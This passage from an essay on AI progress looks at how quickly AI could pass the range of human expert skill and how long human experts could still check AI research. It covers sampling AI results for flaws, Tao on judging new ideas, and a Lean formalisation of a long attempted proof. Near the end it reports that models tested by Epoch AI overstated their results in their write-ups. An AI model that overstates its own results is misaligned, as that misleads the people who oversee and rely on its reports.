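Grace's argument shows that similar brains don't make the human range narrow for AI developers, but it doesn't show that the range is wide. To find out, people have to measure how fast AI is improving at a task and how far apart the human performers are. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, found that AI's efficiency at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the best expert at some task were eight times as efficient as a typical one, AI improving at that rate would cross the gap in three doublings, or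 nine months. If the best expert were 64 times as efficient, it would take 18 months. AI would soon cross even a very wide human range if the trend held, though Bode would be a good warning against relying on a trend that covers less than a year.

A reader replied to Grace that AI might need only one more major insight to become generally intelligent. She answered that she knew of very few areas where a single insight had led to fairly sharp progress in anything important. She was looking for cases in which a technology suddenly advanced by at least 15 years' worth of its earlier progress, and had found about five so far. An insight's effects are usually spread over years because people take time to work out its consequences. This weakens the case for expecting a single new concept to make AI surpass humans overnight, but not the case for expecting a rapid series of ordinary improvements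 to do so.

### How long people could judge the work

How long human experts could tell good AI work from bad also depends on which view of machine ideas is right. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, remembers fellow students who could understand new mathematics but took much longer than the best students. Most of them gave up on research. He thinks every mathematician is about to have the same experience. He says the AI systems he works with already produce "beautiful new ideas", and that we probably can't imagine what future systems will come up with.

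His students lacked time, and if the universality thesis is true, human judges will never lack anything else. They could then check a sample of an AI's work. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 results, 5% of them have a serious flaw, and experts examine 20 chosen at random. The experts have a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of finding at least one flaw. If the ideas are so unfamiliar that experts miss half of the flaws they look at, the chance falls to about 40%, but examining 40 results would raise it back to 64%. If experts could never recognise a flaw in such work, checking more results would not help. A forecaster who believes in universality should therefore expect human judges to become slow and expensive, while one who expects ideas beyond human understanding should expect them to become useless for some kinds of work.

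Even then, people could verify a proof by computer or test whether a prediction came true. But they could no longer judge a plan before carrying it out, which matters most when a bad plan can't be undone.

Ideas that are new but learnable cause a different difficulty, because people may take a long time to see their value. Tao told Patel that Copernicus's theory of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate, because astronomers had spent more than a thousand years adjusting the older theory. Copernicus's theory became the more accurate one only after Kepler replaced its circular orbits with ellipses. Before then, judges scoring the theories on accuracy alone would have rejected the better one. Tao said scientists can usually agree about a single paper in a few years, but that this won't work when machines produce a thousand papers every day.

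People can also use AI to help them judge. McBurnett describes a public project in which about ninety people and their coding agents translated a 940-page attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis into Lean. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI. The project found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. No journal could have refereed it so thoroughly in a few days. In March, Tao expected that whole professions might grow up around this kind of work, such as removing parts of a long Lean proof to see which steps matter. He has since called AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the interesting ones.

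If AI's abilities stay uneven, human judges will probably fall behind first in subjects like mathematics, where a computer can most easily check the answers. AI may take longer to overtake them in subjects where nobody can quickly check an answer, but they will also find it harder to notice when it has. The models that Epoch AI tested overstated their results in their write-ups. The researchers could tell because they had measured the improvement themselves, which they couldn't have done with a proposal for a new economic policy.
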